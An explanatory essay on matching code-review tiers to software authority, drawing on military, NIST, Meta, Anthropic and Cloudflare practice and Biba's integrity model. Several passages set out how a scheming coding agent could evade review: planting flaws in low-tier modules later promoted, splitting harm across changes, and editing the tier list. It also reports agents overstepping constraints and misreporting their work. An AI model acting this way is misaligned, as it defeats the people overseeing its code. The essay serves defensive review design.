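# Code review tiers based on authority, and how a scheming coding agent could defeat them

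## Authority, review tiers and the scheming author

Code review is the examination of a change to software by someone other than its author before the change takes effect. It catches mistakes and stops any one person from altering a company's systems alone. The practice developed among human programmers, who wrote code at roughly the speed their colleagues could read it. AI coding agents have upset that balance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools to use at its own discretion. A coding agent uses such tools to read a codebase, edit it and run tests. An organisation with many agents receives more code than its staff can read closely, so it has to decide which code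 deserves close reading.

One way to allocate review is to sort code changes by the harm they could do. A tier is a class of changes that all receive the same amount of review, and a rating assigns a module or a change to a tier. Automated tests and a quick look might suffice for the lowest tier, while changes in the highest tier get deep review, which is a full examination by the strongest reviewers available, human or machine. But the author of a change, whether a human or an AI agent, may want to plant a flaw and can take the tiers into account when doing so.

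### From a change to running software

According to Google Cloud's published account of its process, a major change needs an approved design document before anyone starts on the code. The author then writes the code and its tests, and automatic checks run on both. Next, a reviewer examines the code, the author's description and the test results. Each directory of code has designated reviewers who must approve any change to it. If the author then alters the code substantially, the approval lapses. Once the tests have passed again, the change merges into the shared codebase that everyone else's work builds on. Google's main codebase holds billions of lines and takes in tens of thousands of changes every workday.

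Merged code does nothing for a customer until it is built and deployed. A build turns the code into something a computer can run. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, defines a build in its *Terminology* as a process that transforms a set of inputs into a set of outputs. A provenance record is signed evidence of who or what produced a piece of software, from which source and by which build. *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum's chapter in a book on Google's engineering practice, describes an automated process that assembles code, configuration and other components into a release candidate. The candidate then moves through a series of test environments and sometimes reaches production, the live system. Deployment is the step that puts it into production. Google Cloud deploys in waves, beginning with a few copies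 of a service and comparing them with copies that lack the change. The whole rollout typically takes a week.

Sabotage can happen at any of these stages, and SLSA lists real cases. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build, so reading the source code would not have exposed it. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the code submitted a change that redirected funds to the contractor. An AI coding agent is in a similar position to that contractor. Provenance records help against tampering like the SolarWinds attack, but they do little against a harmful change that went through every official step, because the record of that change will be accurate.

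Following NIST's glossary, a module is a distinct part of a program with a defined interface and purpose. A dependency is code that other software needs in order to run or be built. In SLSA, the term covers only packages that go into a build, while Tannenbaum also includes services reached over a network and even the operating system. Under either definition, a program's SLSA security level does not indicate how secure its dependencies are, and they must meet levels of their own. NIST's glossary defines a privilege as a right that gives its holder access to something otherwise restricted.

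### What authority is

Authority is what a piece of running software is both permitted and able to do, such as change access rights, move money or deploy other code. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that has permission to publish posts on a social media site but no way of reaching the site. The system can't use that permission until it gets access.

However, a program can be permitted to do things that nobody intended it to do. Miller and Shapiro's example in *Paradigm Regained* is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, respond to the player and perhaps save to a single file. On the operating systems widely used when they wrote, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could have searched the user's email and sold what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. Solitaire would be in the bottom tier if it were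 rated by its purpose, but a rating by authority has to be based on what the system would let it do.

Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to the things it can reach directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. The computer scientist Alan Karp gave a simpler example in *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list discussion that David Nicol began. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page, yet anybody who requests the page sees what is in the file. Karp added that a program's authority changes whenever something it calls starts to behave differently, even if its own permissions stay the same, so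 a company that checks only its list of permissions would miss the change.

### Four pieces of software

Suppose a company keeps four pieces of software in one codebase. The first is a date-formatting library, which turns a stored timestamp into text such as "3 March 2027". It opens no files and sends nothing over the network. A library runs with the permissions of whatever program calls it, so its rating also depends on its callers. When the company rates this library, its only caller is a page that displays the staff holiday calendar, and the library goes into the lowest tier.

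The company puts its report generator in the middle tier. The program reads sales and customer records and emails weekly summaries to managers. A flaw in it could leak the records or misstate the figures, but the program cannot alter the records.

The top tier holds a deployment tool and an access-control service. The deployment tool installs releases on the production servers, so whoever controls it can run any code there. The access-control service controls which people and programs may read or change what. It might store no customer data, so a reviewer who asked only what data it touches could mistake it for a minor component. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) calls this kind of power "gatekeeping": an agent with no direct access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, and conventional permission reviews can miss that. The paper discusses AI agents,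 but its argument also applies to any service that grants access to others.

### Accidents and size

The expected harm of a change is *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance of a fault and *h* is the harm the fault would do. Authority affects *h*, but it is easily confused with *p*, which many review practices address. A new layout for the calendar page might break one time in ten and confuse a few employees about their holidays, whereas a change to the access-control service might go wrong one time in ten thousand but expose the payroll to a stranger. Tests and gradual rollouts mostly reduce *p*, and there are many accidental faults for them to catch. Tannenbaum attributes a large share of the bugs that reach production to "silly" configuration problems. But *p* is an accident rate, and an author who plants a flaw deliberately decides whether it is there, so a module's good safety record is little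 evidence against sabotage.

Size is also a poor stand-in for authority, because it predicts how long a reviewer will need but not how much harm a change could do. *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, a summary of older data from the company, reports that small changes got through review within an hour and larger ones within five. But one altered line in the access-control service could let everyone in, while a thousand new lines in the date library could at worst break the calendar page, provided nothing else uses the library. Google Cloud warns that any change can break things, "however big or small".

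### The scheming agent and its neighbours

A scheming agent is an AI agent that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), based on joint work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines scheming in nearly the same way and compares the scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then covers the tracks. A trader who does this well looks as lawful as an honest colleague, and more successful. Meinke's definition, in the talk *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* on Apollo's research, covers hiding capabilities as well as aims. A scheming coding agent might therefore write good code almost all the time, and its reviewers might underrate what it could do. Whether real agents have such motives is an empirical question.

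Developers see careless agents far more often than scheming ones. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Among the failures it catalogued, 38.33% involved an agent overstepping a developer's constraints, 22.58% an inaccurate report of the agent's own work, and 17.82% faulty code. The study calls all of these "misalignment", meaning a mismatch with what the developer wanted, and the term implies no hidden aim. In many of the cases where an agent overstepped constraints, the developer's instructions had left a gap and the agent had filled it with a plausible guess. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked for a couple of small refactors (changes that tidy code without altering what the program does) and watched the agent send the finished work straight to the shared repository without asking.

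Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use "misalignment" for harm that an AI system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent, and "mistakes" for harm it causes unknowingly. Misalignment in this sense is broader than scheming because it includes systems that don't try to hide what they are doing. Shah and colleagues expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on human ones, because a system that makes a mistake isn't trying to evade these checks. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. In practice, the same evidence often fits both a mistake and misalignment. An agent that reports passing tests it never ran may be sloppy or may be hiding something.

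A hijacked agent, by contrast, serves an outsider. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, and the agent follows them. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people attempted over 250,000 such attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. NIST's request for information distinguishes these attacks from backdoors planted in models and from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. The scheming agent belongs in the last category. Filtering what it reads would not remove its misaligned objective, because the objective did not come from that material.

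### What the tiers take for granted

A company that relies on tiers to contain such an author is making three assumptions.

Tiered review relies on each module keeping the authority it had when it was rated. The date library was rated in the lowest tier when only the calendar page used it. If the access-control service starts using it a year later, perhaps to work out when somebody's access expires, the same code runs with top-tier authority. This is promotion, which happens when code comes to be used with more authority than its rating reflects. A scheming agent could exploit it by leaving a flaw in a low-rated module that is later promoted.

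Reviewers approve changes one at a time, so the company also assumes that harm is visible in a single change. Tannenbaum describes accidental exceptions, in which two changes to completely different files cause a test to fail only when both are in place. This happens most days at Google's scale. A scheming agent could create such an exception deliberately by dividing harmful logic among several changes that each look harmless.

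The remaining assumption is that the author cannot influence the rating. The example company keeps its ratings in a file that lists every module with its tier. Google keeps much of its configuration in the same version-control system as its code, under the same review. If a company stores its tier list this way, an author can propose edits to it. A scheming agent could alter the list so that its own later work falls into a tier with less review.

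## The case for matching review to authority

Meta once required a review for every change to its code, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). By 2026 its reviewers could not keep up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that in one year the amount of code in each human-merged change grew by 105.9%, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in changes. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

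Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, has had the same experience. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports a 200% rise in code per engineer within a year, and customers told the company that many of their changes were skimmed rather than read closely. Growth then sped up. *How the Claude Code team does code review*, by Wang, Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt (2026), reports that about 2,500 changes a day entered Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September.

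Advocates of tiers argue that a company in this position gains little by reviewing every change equally. Suppose the company with the date library and the access-control service merges 1,000 changes a day, and its reviewers have 50 hours in total. Split equally, that is three minutes per change, which is too short to understand a new function, let alone find a deliberately hidden flaw. If 20 of the changes touch the deployment tool or the access-control service, the company could spend an hour and a half on each of those and still have over a minute for each of the other 980, which would lose little because a three-minute review wasn't very useful anyway.

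The trade makes sense only if some changes could do far more harm than others and the company can tell in advance which ones. Authority is an attractive measure because software can do no more damage than its authority allows. This is close to true by definition, since authority includes the effects that software causes through other programs. Authority therefore caps *h* in the expected harm *p* × *h*. An author who plants a flaw can raise *p* to 1, but the cap on *h* still limits the expected harm. In principle, tiers based on authority should protect better against a hostile author than tiers based on accident rates. However, most people who designed tiers had accidents in mind, and their systems vary widely in how much they measure authority.

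### Control categories in a military standard

The US Department of Defense developed a version of this idea for weapons and other hardware that contains software. Its safety standard *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) normally rates a hazard by the severity and probability of the possible accident. For hardware, engineers can often estimate the probability from records of past failures. For a single software function, the standard calls such an estimate "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on historical data. It therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware. This amounts to using authority instead of *p*, for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

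The standard has five control categories. An autonomous function (category 1) controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a problem and intervene before an accident. A semi-autonomous function (category 2) controls the same kind of hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. Category 2 also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident. A "redundant fault tolerant" function (category 3) issues commands that a person or another system has to complete, and every hazardous condition has independent backups. An influential function (category 4) gives operators information for their decisions, but they don't need to act on it to avoid an accident. A function with no safety impact (category 5) neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides or carries safety information.

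Severity has four levels. A catastrophic accident could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. In financial terms, a critical accident costs at least $1 million and a marginal one at least $100,000, and anything below that is negligible. The control category and the severity together give a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5:

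| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the minimum amount of checking. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, so only three of the twenty combinations require it. Index 3 drops the design analysis as well, and index 4 requires only safety testing. Index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety.

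Smith's conference briefing on the standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), sets out the procedure in steps, beginning with a hazard. Suppose a program fills a fuel tank at an airfield. The tank could overflow and start a fire that kills someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The next step is to determine how much control the program has. If it runs the pump alone, and fuel would spill before anyone could intervene, it is in category 1 and gets index 1. If the designers add an independent float switch that stops the pump in time, the program moves to category 2, but its index is still 1 because the possible accident is catastrophic. It gets index 2 only if an operator has to complete each command and independent backups cover each hazardous condition. A program that only charts fuel levels to help staff plan deliveries would be in category 4, with index 3. The index also depends on severity. If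 the autonomous program filled a water tank instead, and the worst overflow would do $200,000 of damage, its index would be 3.

Smith's last step is to check whether the engineers did the required work. If they skipped tasks at index 1, they must record the software's contribution to the hazard as a high risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk, and must document the choice. A company could copy this rule for code review, so that nobody could skip a deep review without being recorded as the person who decided to.

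The control categories measure authority quite directly, because they describe what a function can bring about and whether anything could stop it. The ratings also depend on the surrounding system, so identical code can be rated differently in different systems, and engineers following the standard re-evaluate older functions when they reuse them in a larger combination of systems. But the standard addresses unintentional harm. Its lower categories give credit for independent safeguards, and a safeguard may not be independent of the function it guards if the same hostile author wrote both. A company that adapted the categories for AI-written code would need to give that credit only where somebody else had written the safeguard or examined it closely.

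### NIST's definition of critical software

Few companies control fuel pumps, and a definition that NIST published in 2021 is easier to apply to ordinary business software. A presidential order on cybersecurity had called for extra protection of the critical software that federal agencies use, and it left NIST to decide what "critical" meant. NIST counts software as critical if the software, or a component it directly depends on, has at least one of five attributes:

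- It is designed to run with elevated privilege or to manage privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
- It is designed to control access to data or to operational technology, meaning the systems that run physical equipment.
- It performs a function critical to trust, which includes security functions such as network protection.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

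All five attributes concern what the software can do or what other systems trust it to do. None concerns its size, failure rate or author. In the example company, the access-control service has two of the attributes, because it manages privileges and controls access to data. The deployment tool qualifies through its privileged access to the production servers. The date library has none of the attributes, and the report generator probably has none either, because it reads customer records but doesn't control who else may read them. NIST's definition would therefore separate the top tier from everything else, but it would group the report generator, which could leak every customer record, with the date library. A company that wanted a middle tier would have to define it itself.

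The rule about dependencies extends only one step. If a staff portal relies on a login library that manages privileges, the portal counts as critical, but a dashboard that relies only on the portal does not. The rule also makes a program critical only because of what that program relies on, so the date library would not become critical in its own right if the access-control service began to use it, even though the library would then run with the service's authority. Some limit is practical because following every chain of dependencies to its end could make most of a modern codebase critical, again leaving reviewers with too much code to review closely.

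NIST also excludes software that is used solely for research or testing and never goes into production. Such software usually has little authority, so excluding it saves effort and adds little risk, provided it stays out of production. However, a test suite can affect production without running there, because its results help determine which changes are merged.

The words "designed to" also limit NIST's definition in a subtler way. Nobody designed the Solitaire game in Miller and Shapiro's example to read its user's email, but the operating system would have let it. A company that applied the definition by reading product descriptions would miss this kind of authority. To find it, the company would have to check what permissions its software runs with. Even so, NIST's five attributes are closer to a pure measure of authority than anything Meta, Anthropic or Cloudflare uses to rate individual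 changes.

### Meta's risk scores

Meta now lets some code changes, which it calls diffs, merge without human review. It chooses them with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). RADAR relies heavily on the Diff Risk Score, a prediction of how likely a change is to cause a production incident (a failure in the live service). Meta (2025) traces the score to code freezes, when some teams would block all changes to major parts of the codebase at sensitive times, such as the week of holiday shopping. Once each change had a score, teams could let the safer ones through. During a partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on production. Meta has since found 19 uses for its risk tools.

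*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model behind the score works. Meta's engineers took a language model already trained on the company's code changes and trained it further on past changes labeled 0 or 1 for risk. The model reads a new change with its title, summary and test plan, and the probability it gives to the label "1" is the risk score. As an example of the accuracy Meta aims for, Adams and colleagues describe flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. At that accuracy, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

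In RADAR the score is one gate among several:

1. RADAR separates human-written changes from automated ones and sorts the automated ones by source. If a fixed script makes the same mechanical edit in many places, Meta vets the script once and the individual edits skip AI review.
2. AI-written changes have to come from an approved source. Many come from RACER, a Meta tool in which an AI agent carries out preset tasks such as removing unused code. Each type of task needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reverts (merged changes that somebody later undid), and there is a cap on how many of its changes can merge in a day.
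3. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and code that needs additional reviews.
4. The risk score must be low enough. RACER tasks with a good safety record can merge changes from the lowest-risk 50%, and other AI sources from the lowest-risk 20%. For human authors the default is 5%.
5. An AI reviewer reads the change. It can accept only if it puts every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or new tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a logic error or a security weakness sends the change to a person.
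6. An approved automated change waits for a set period before it merges, and a human reviewer can still reject it during that time.

Each organisation within Meta can adjust these settings. One has relaxed the score threshold for automated changes so far that the score hardly matters, and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed had one third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the incident rate. These ratios are weaker evidence for automated review than they seem, because RADAR's gates picked changes that looked safe, and those should rarely fail whoever reviews them. Suppose simple clean-ups cause an incident once in 50,000 changes, all other changes do so once in 1,000, and review makes no difference to either rate. If RADAR handled only the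 clean-ups, its incident rate would be one fiftieth of the rest, just as Meta found. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned to RADAR at random. They also calculated the rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it did not merge itself. Some of those may never have been merged, and unmerged changes cannot cause incidents.

According to a footnote in the paper, domain experts examined all the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. This is weak evidence, because the company was assessing its own system in hindsight. To get stronger evidence, Meta would need to send a random half of the changes that pass all the gates to human reviewers.

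In a randomised trial at Meta, Paraspatki and colleagues took more than 15,000 changes from the top 5% by risk score and gave a random selection of them an additional reviewer, plus a warning that the author could override. The fraction of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold increased by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The extra attention evidently led authors to alter risky changes. But the trial measured success with the risk score itself, so it does not show how many incidents the extra reviewers prevented.

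The Diff Risk Score mainly measures *p*. It is somewhat related to authority, because code that cannot affect the live service cannot cause an incident there. That relation doesn't hold for harm that leaves every service running. For example, a change that gave a contractor access to the payroll might never appear in Meta's incident records. RADAR accounts for authority mostly through its exclusions, which cover financial-reporting code and RACER tasks aimed at sensitive areas.

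### Human approval at the Claude Code team

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team that maintains it no longer tries to have a person read every change. Wang and the other two engineers consider "did a human read the code?" a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. They want most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

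A change first goes through tests and a review by a second Claude agent. Several more agents then look for bugs in parallel while others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two people. Some parts of the codebase always require a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automatic checks, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

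That short list rates code by authority. Billing code moves money, the auto-updater installs software on users' computers, and the configuration files control what checks later changes will face. The classifier is harder to place because it rates individual changes by risk, which presumably combines the chance of a mistake with the harm it could do. Written lists may become more important as the codebase grows. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. If so, reviewers can't be expected to remember which modules are powerful, and someone has to keep a current written list.

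Merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Those figures are evidence against the fear that less human review means more broken code, but they don't imply fewer broken changes in total. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20%. Wang et al. warn that saving review time is pointless if engineers spend it on repairs. The tiers are also one layer among several, and without a comparison group, better models or better tests could have produced the same improvement.

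Only machines review changes in the lowest tier, so the quality of machine review matters most there. Machine review does find things that people miss or skip. When Anthropic introduced its multi-agent reviewer, the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, although people still approved the changes at the time. paddo objects that every reviewer in the current process is Claude, so they may all share a blind spot. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found at least one serious bug that held up when Claude checked it. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes. paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", since one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews and some of the bugs had entered the code after Claude's review. Still, it suggests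 that a company should try a different reviewing model before it removes people from a tier.

### Cloudflare's rules for size and file path

Machine review costs less than human review, but it isn't free. One change to Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ, and paddo notes that the reviewer now stops after three. Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, uses tiers to limit this cost. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that has reviewed tens of thousands of proposed changes, and it shows a simplified version of the code that sorts them into tiers.

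Any change that touches a security-sensitive file gets a full review. Otherwise, a change of up to 10 lines is "trivial" and one of up to 100 lines is "lite", provided it touches no more than 20 files. All other changes get a full review. A trivial change gets two AI agents, a general reviewer and a coordinator that runs on a cheaper model than usual. A lite change gets four agents, and a full review uses seven or more, including specialists in security and performance. The system is biased towards approval, so one warning on an otherwise clean change will not block it. In an emergency, a human reviewer can force approval by writing "break glass" in a comment.

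These rules sort changes mostly by size and judge authority by the names of files and folders. According to the post, any path that sounds even remotely security-related, such as `auth/` or `crypto/`, triggers a full review. That would work well for the example company's access-control service. But a one-line change to the deployment tool would count as trivial if the tool were in a folder called `releases/` that Cloudflare's list did not include, while every specialist would review a 200-line rewrite of the date library. Cloudflare's rule relies on powerful code having a recognisable name. A company could avoid relying on names by keeping a list of modules and the permissions they run with, and looking up each changed file there.

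The size limits are easier to defend as a way to save money. Longer changes take more work to read and have more room for mistakes, but Cloudflare doesn't claim in its post that they are more powerful. Anthropic's commercial review product similarly assigns more agents to large or complex changes.

### How developers supervise agents without tiers

All these systems apply one rule to everyone in an organisation or team. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how developers supervise agents when they can choose how to do it. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in August and September 2026. Such developers are no longer unusual. They made up 31% of respondents in a large 2025 survey that the paper cites, and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

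The developers' answers support the claim that attention is scarce. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or other worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavier users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

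Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in different activities. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities. If developers were already matching oversight to possible harm, the activity would probably have mattered more. Activity is only a rough guide to authority, since fixing a bug in a calendar and fixing one in an access-control service are the same activity. Still, the result suggests that personal habit plays a large part in how closely people watch their agents, which is a reason for a company to set tiers centrally.

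The sample is a weak basis for precise estimates. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless and duplicate ones, and relied on self-reported behaviour. The survey is more useful for distinguishing between reviewing code and approving actions. An agent that deletes data or reads a password while it works may leave no trace in the change it submits. Code review tiers depend on the authority of the finished software, so they don't stop an agent from misusing the authority it has while writing that software. A company has to limit the agent's authority separately. In more than half of the answers about what would justify greater autonomy, respondents wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible.

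### The missing hostile author

Meta and Anthropic both judge their systems by reverts and incidents, which only include flaws that somebody noticed. Accidental bugs often come to light because ordinary use triggers them and nobody has tried to hide them. A planted flaw might do nothing until its author wanted to use it, and until then both companies would count the change as safe. If the flaw did come to light, it would add only one incident across RADAR's 331,720 merged changes, which would barely alter the incident rate even if that incident did more harm than all the others put together.

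The track records that earn AI sources more trust have the same weakness. A RACER task can qualify for automatic merging after 60 days with no incidents and few reverts. This is a sensible test for a tool that makes random mistakes, because one that made many would probably fail. But a scheming agent that wrote good code almost all the time could pass as easily as an honest one.

To test the tiers against such an author, a company would have to submit deliberate flaws to every tier and count how many got past review, stopping each one before it reached production. The Claude Code team already does something similar with accidental flaws. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to its AI reviewer only if the reviewer's score on those cases improves. Deliberate flaws could be added to those test cases, but how informative the results were would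 depend on the skill of the people or models writing the flaws.

How worrying a poor result would be depends on what the tiers measure. A company that rates strictly by authority accepts that some flaws will get through its lowest tier, because the software there can do little harm. If it missed half of the planted flaws in the date library, the staff holiday calendar might show some wrong dates. A company that rates by accident risk or size has more reason to worry, because its lowest tier may include a short, tidy change to the deployment tool.

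## The case that code must be as trustworthy as whatever relies on it

According to a long-standing view in computer security, the review a module needs depends on the most powerful software that relies on it. The saboteur of XZ Utils, for example, altered a compression library to get at the remote-login software that loaded it. A reviewer who judged the date library only by what it does would leave it in the lowest tier no matter what software came to rely on it.

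### Biba's integrity levels

In the 1970s the US Air Force was developing a secure version of Multics, a multi-user operating system. The Air Force's rules for classified information dealt with leaks. Kenneth Biba proposed matching rules against sabotage in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report from MITRE, an Air Force research contractor. One example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot express both requirements.

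Biba's solution was to give every program and file a separate integrity level, which ranks how safely others can assume that nobody has corrupted it. A file's level reflects the damage that sabotaging it could do. A program's level depends on how far its user deserves trust and on what its job requires. The strict version of the model has three rules:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.
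- A program may modify a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's.
- A program may call on another running program only if the other program's level is no higher than its own.

The rule on reading files is less obvious than the rule on modifying them. Biba explained it by comparing a knife attack with poisoned food. Keeping attackers at a distance prevents a stabbing, but they could still poison the food if they worked as cooks. Similarly, a saboteur who never touches anything important can still do damage if a trusted program acts on untrusted material they supplied.

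Together, the rules on reading and modifying stop corruption from moving up through a chain of programs. If a program *s* reads file *o*₁ and then modifies file *o*₂, the rules require that *l*(*o*₂) ≤ *l*(*s*) ≤ *l*(*o*₁), where *l* is the integrity level. If another program then reads *o*₂ and modifies *o*₃, then *l*(*o*₃) ≤ *l*(*o*₂). However long the chain is, the last file never ranks above the first, so nobody can corrupt a top-level file by starting from a lower one.

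Biba applied the reading rule to execution too, because running a program involves reading instructions from its file, and those instructions determine what the computer does next. Biba's example is a subroutine that finds the best route for a logistics program. Programs at every level should be free to use the subroutine, but it needs at least as much protection from tampering as the most important program that uses it.

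Biba also described a "low-water mark" version, in which a program may read anything, but each read resets its level to the lower of its own, *l*(*s*), and that of what it read, *l*(*o*). From then on it can't modify anything above that level. MITRE's report calls the results "rather disagreeable". A program can lose the ability to change files that its job requires, and the only way to restore it is to restart the program. An audit version records the lowest level of information that could have contaminated each file, but doesn't block anything.

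Biba recommended the strict version but suggested a "ring policy" for places that found it too cumbersome. The ring policy keeps the rule on modifying and drops the rule on reading, so programmers have to check for themselves that the libraries they use are sound. A company that rates each module only by its own authority has adopted something close to the ring policy. Deep review protects the access-control service from direct changes, but the tiers don't limit what the service loads.

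Biba assumed that someone outside the system had checked the programs and assigned the right levels. In a company that uses tiers, code review has to do that job.

### The dependency rule

Number the example company's tiers from 1 to 3, with 3 the highest, and let *a*(*n*) be the tier that module *n* deserves for its own authority. A program with authority *a*(*n*) needs an integrity level at least that high, because anyone who corrupted it could use its powers. Running the program means reading its own code, the libraries it loads and the libraries that those load in turn. By Biba's reading rule, each of these must have at least the program's level. If several programs use a module *m*, the most powerful one sets the requirement:

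*r*(*m*) = max *a*(*n*)

Here *r*(*m*) is the rating that *m* needs, and *n* ranges over *m* and every module that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

NIST's catalogue of security controls contains the same principle. *SA-8(9) Trusted Components*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires a component to be trustworthy to a level "commensurate with the security dependencies it supports". According to the guidance, this requires measuring a component's trustworthiness and the trust others place in it on the same scale. Review tiers could provide that scale.

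The words "through others" matter because they include indirect dependencies, which NIST's definition of critical software leaves out. In 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the Java logging library log4j. Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025) point out in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* that many projects that had never chosen log4j were vulnerable because a library they had chosen relied on it.

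Now suppose the access-control service imports the date library to work out when a contractor's access expires, and that the date library relies on a small time-zone package. The ratings change as follows:

| Module | Own authority | Required rating before the import | Required rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-zone package | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Date library | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calendar page | 1 | 1 | 1 |
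| Report generator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access-control service | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployment tool | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The calendar page stays in the lowest tier because nothing more powerful relies on it. The date library and the time-zone package move to the top tier, even though their code has not changed.

If its author might be hostile, the date library belongs in the top tier because the service loads it, even if the service only uses it to print dates in a log. An accidental bug would then do little more than spoil the log, but a planted flaw could do much more, because many programming languages put no barriers between the parts of a program. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) studied npm, the main collection of reusable JavaScript packages, and found that any package has the full privileges of the application that loads it.

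The company could give the library and the time-zone package deep reviews, or refuse the import and have the service's own team write the few lines the service needs. Biba advised avoiding outside code wherever practical in the most trusted part of Multics. A low-water-mark system would allow the import but take away the service's power to change access rights, which would make the service useless.

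The service could instead use a separate, deeply reviewed copy of the library. The ordinary library could then stay in the lowest tier, and its changes would need deep review only when somebody updated the copy. But fixes would reach the service late. Zimmermann and colleagues describe this problem in npm, where projects that lock their dependencies to fixed versions miss security patches until somebody regenerates the lock.

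### Compilers and build tools

The dependency rule also covers tools that never run in production. A compiler, for example, translates source code into a program that a computer can run. The compiler reads its own code as it runs, so its level can be no higher than that code's level. It also can't write a file above its own level, so the finished program's level can be no higher than the compiler's. A compiler therefore needs at least the level required for the most powerful program it builds. The same is true of any test or packaging tool that could alter the finished program.

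Biba encountered this problem in Multics. The compiler's library routines seemed to be the only outside code that the trusted core could not avoid using, and the report proposes a single copy of them that nothing outside the core can modify.

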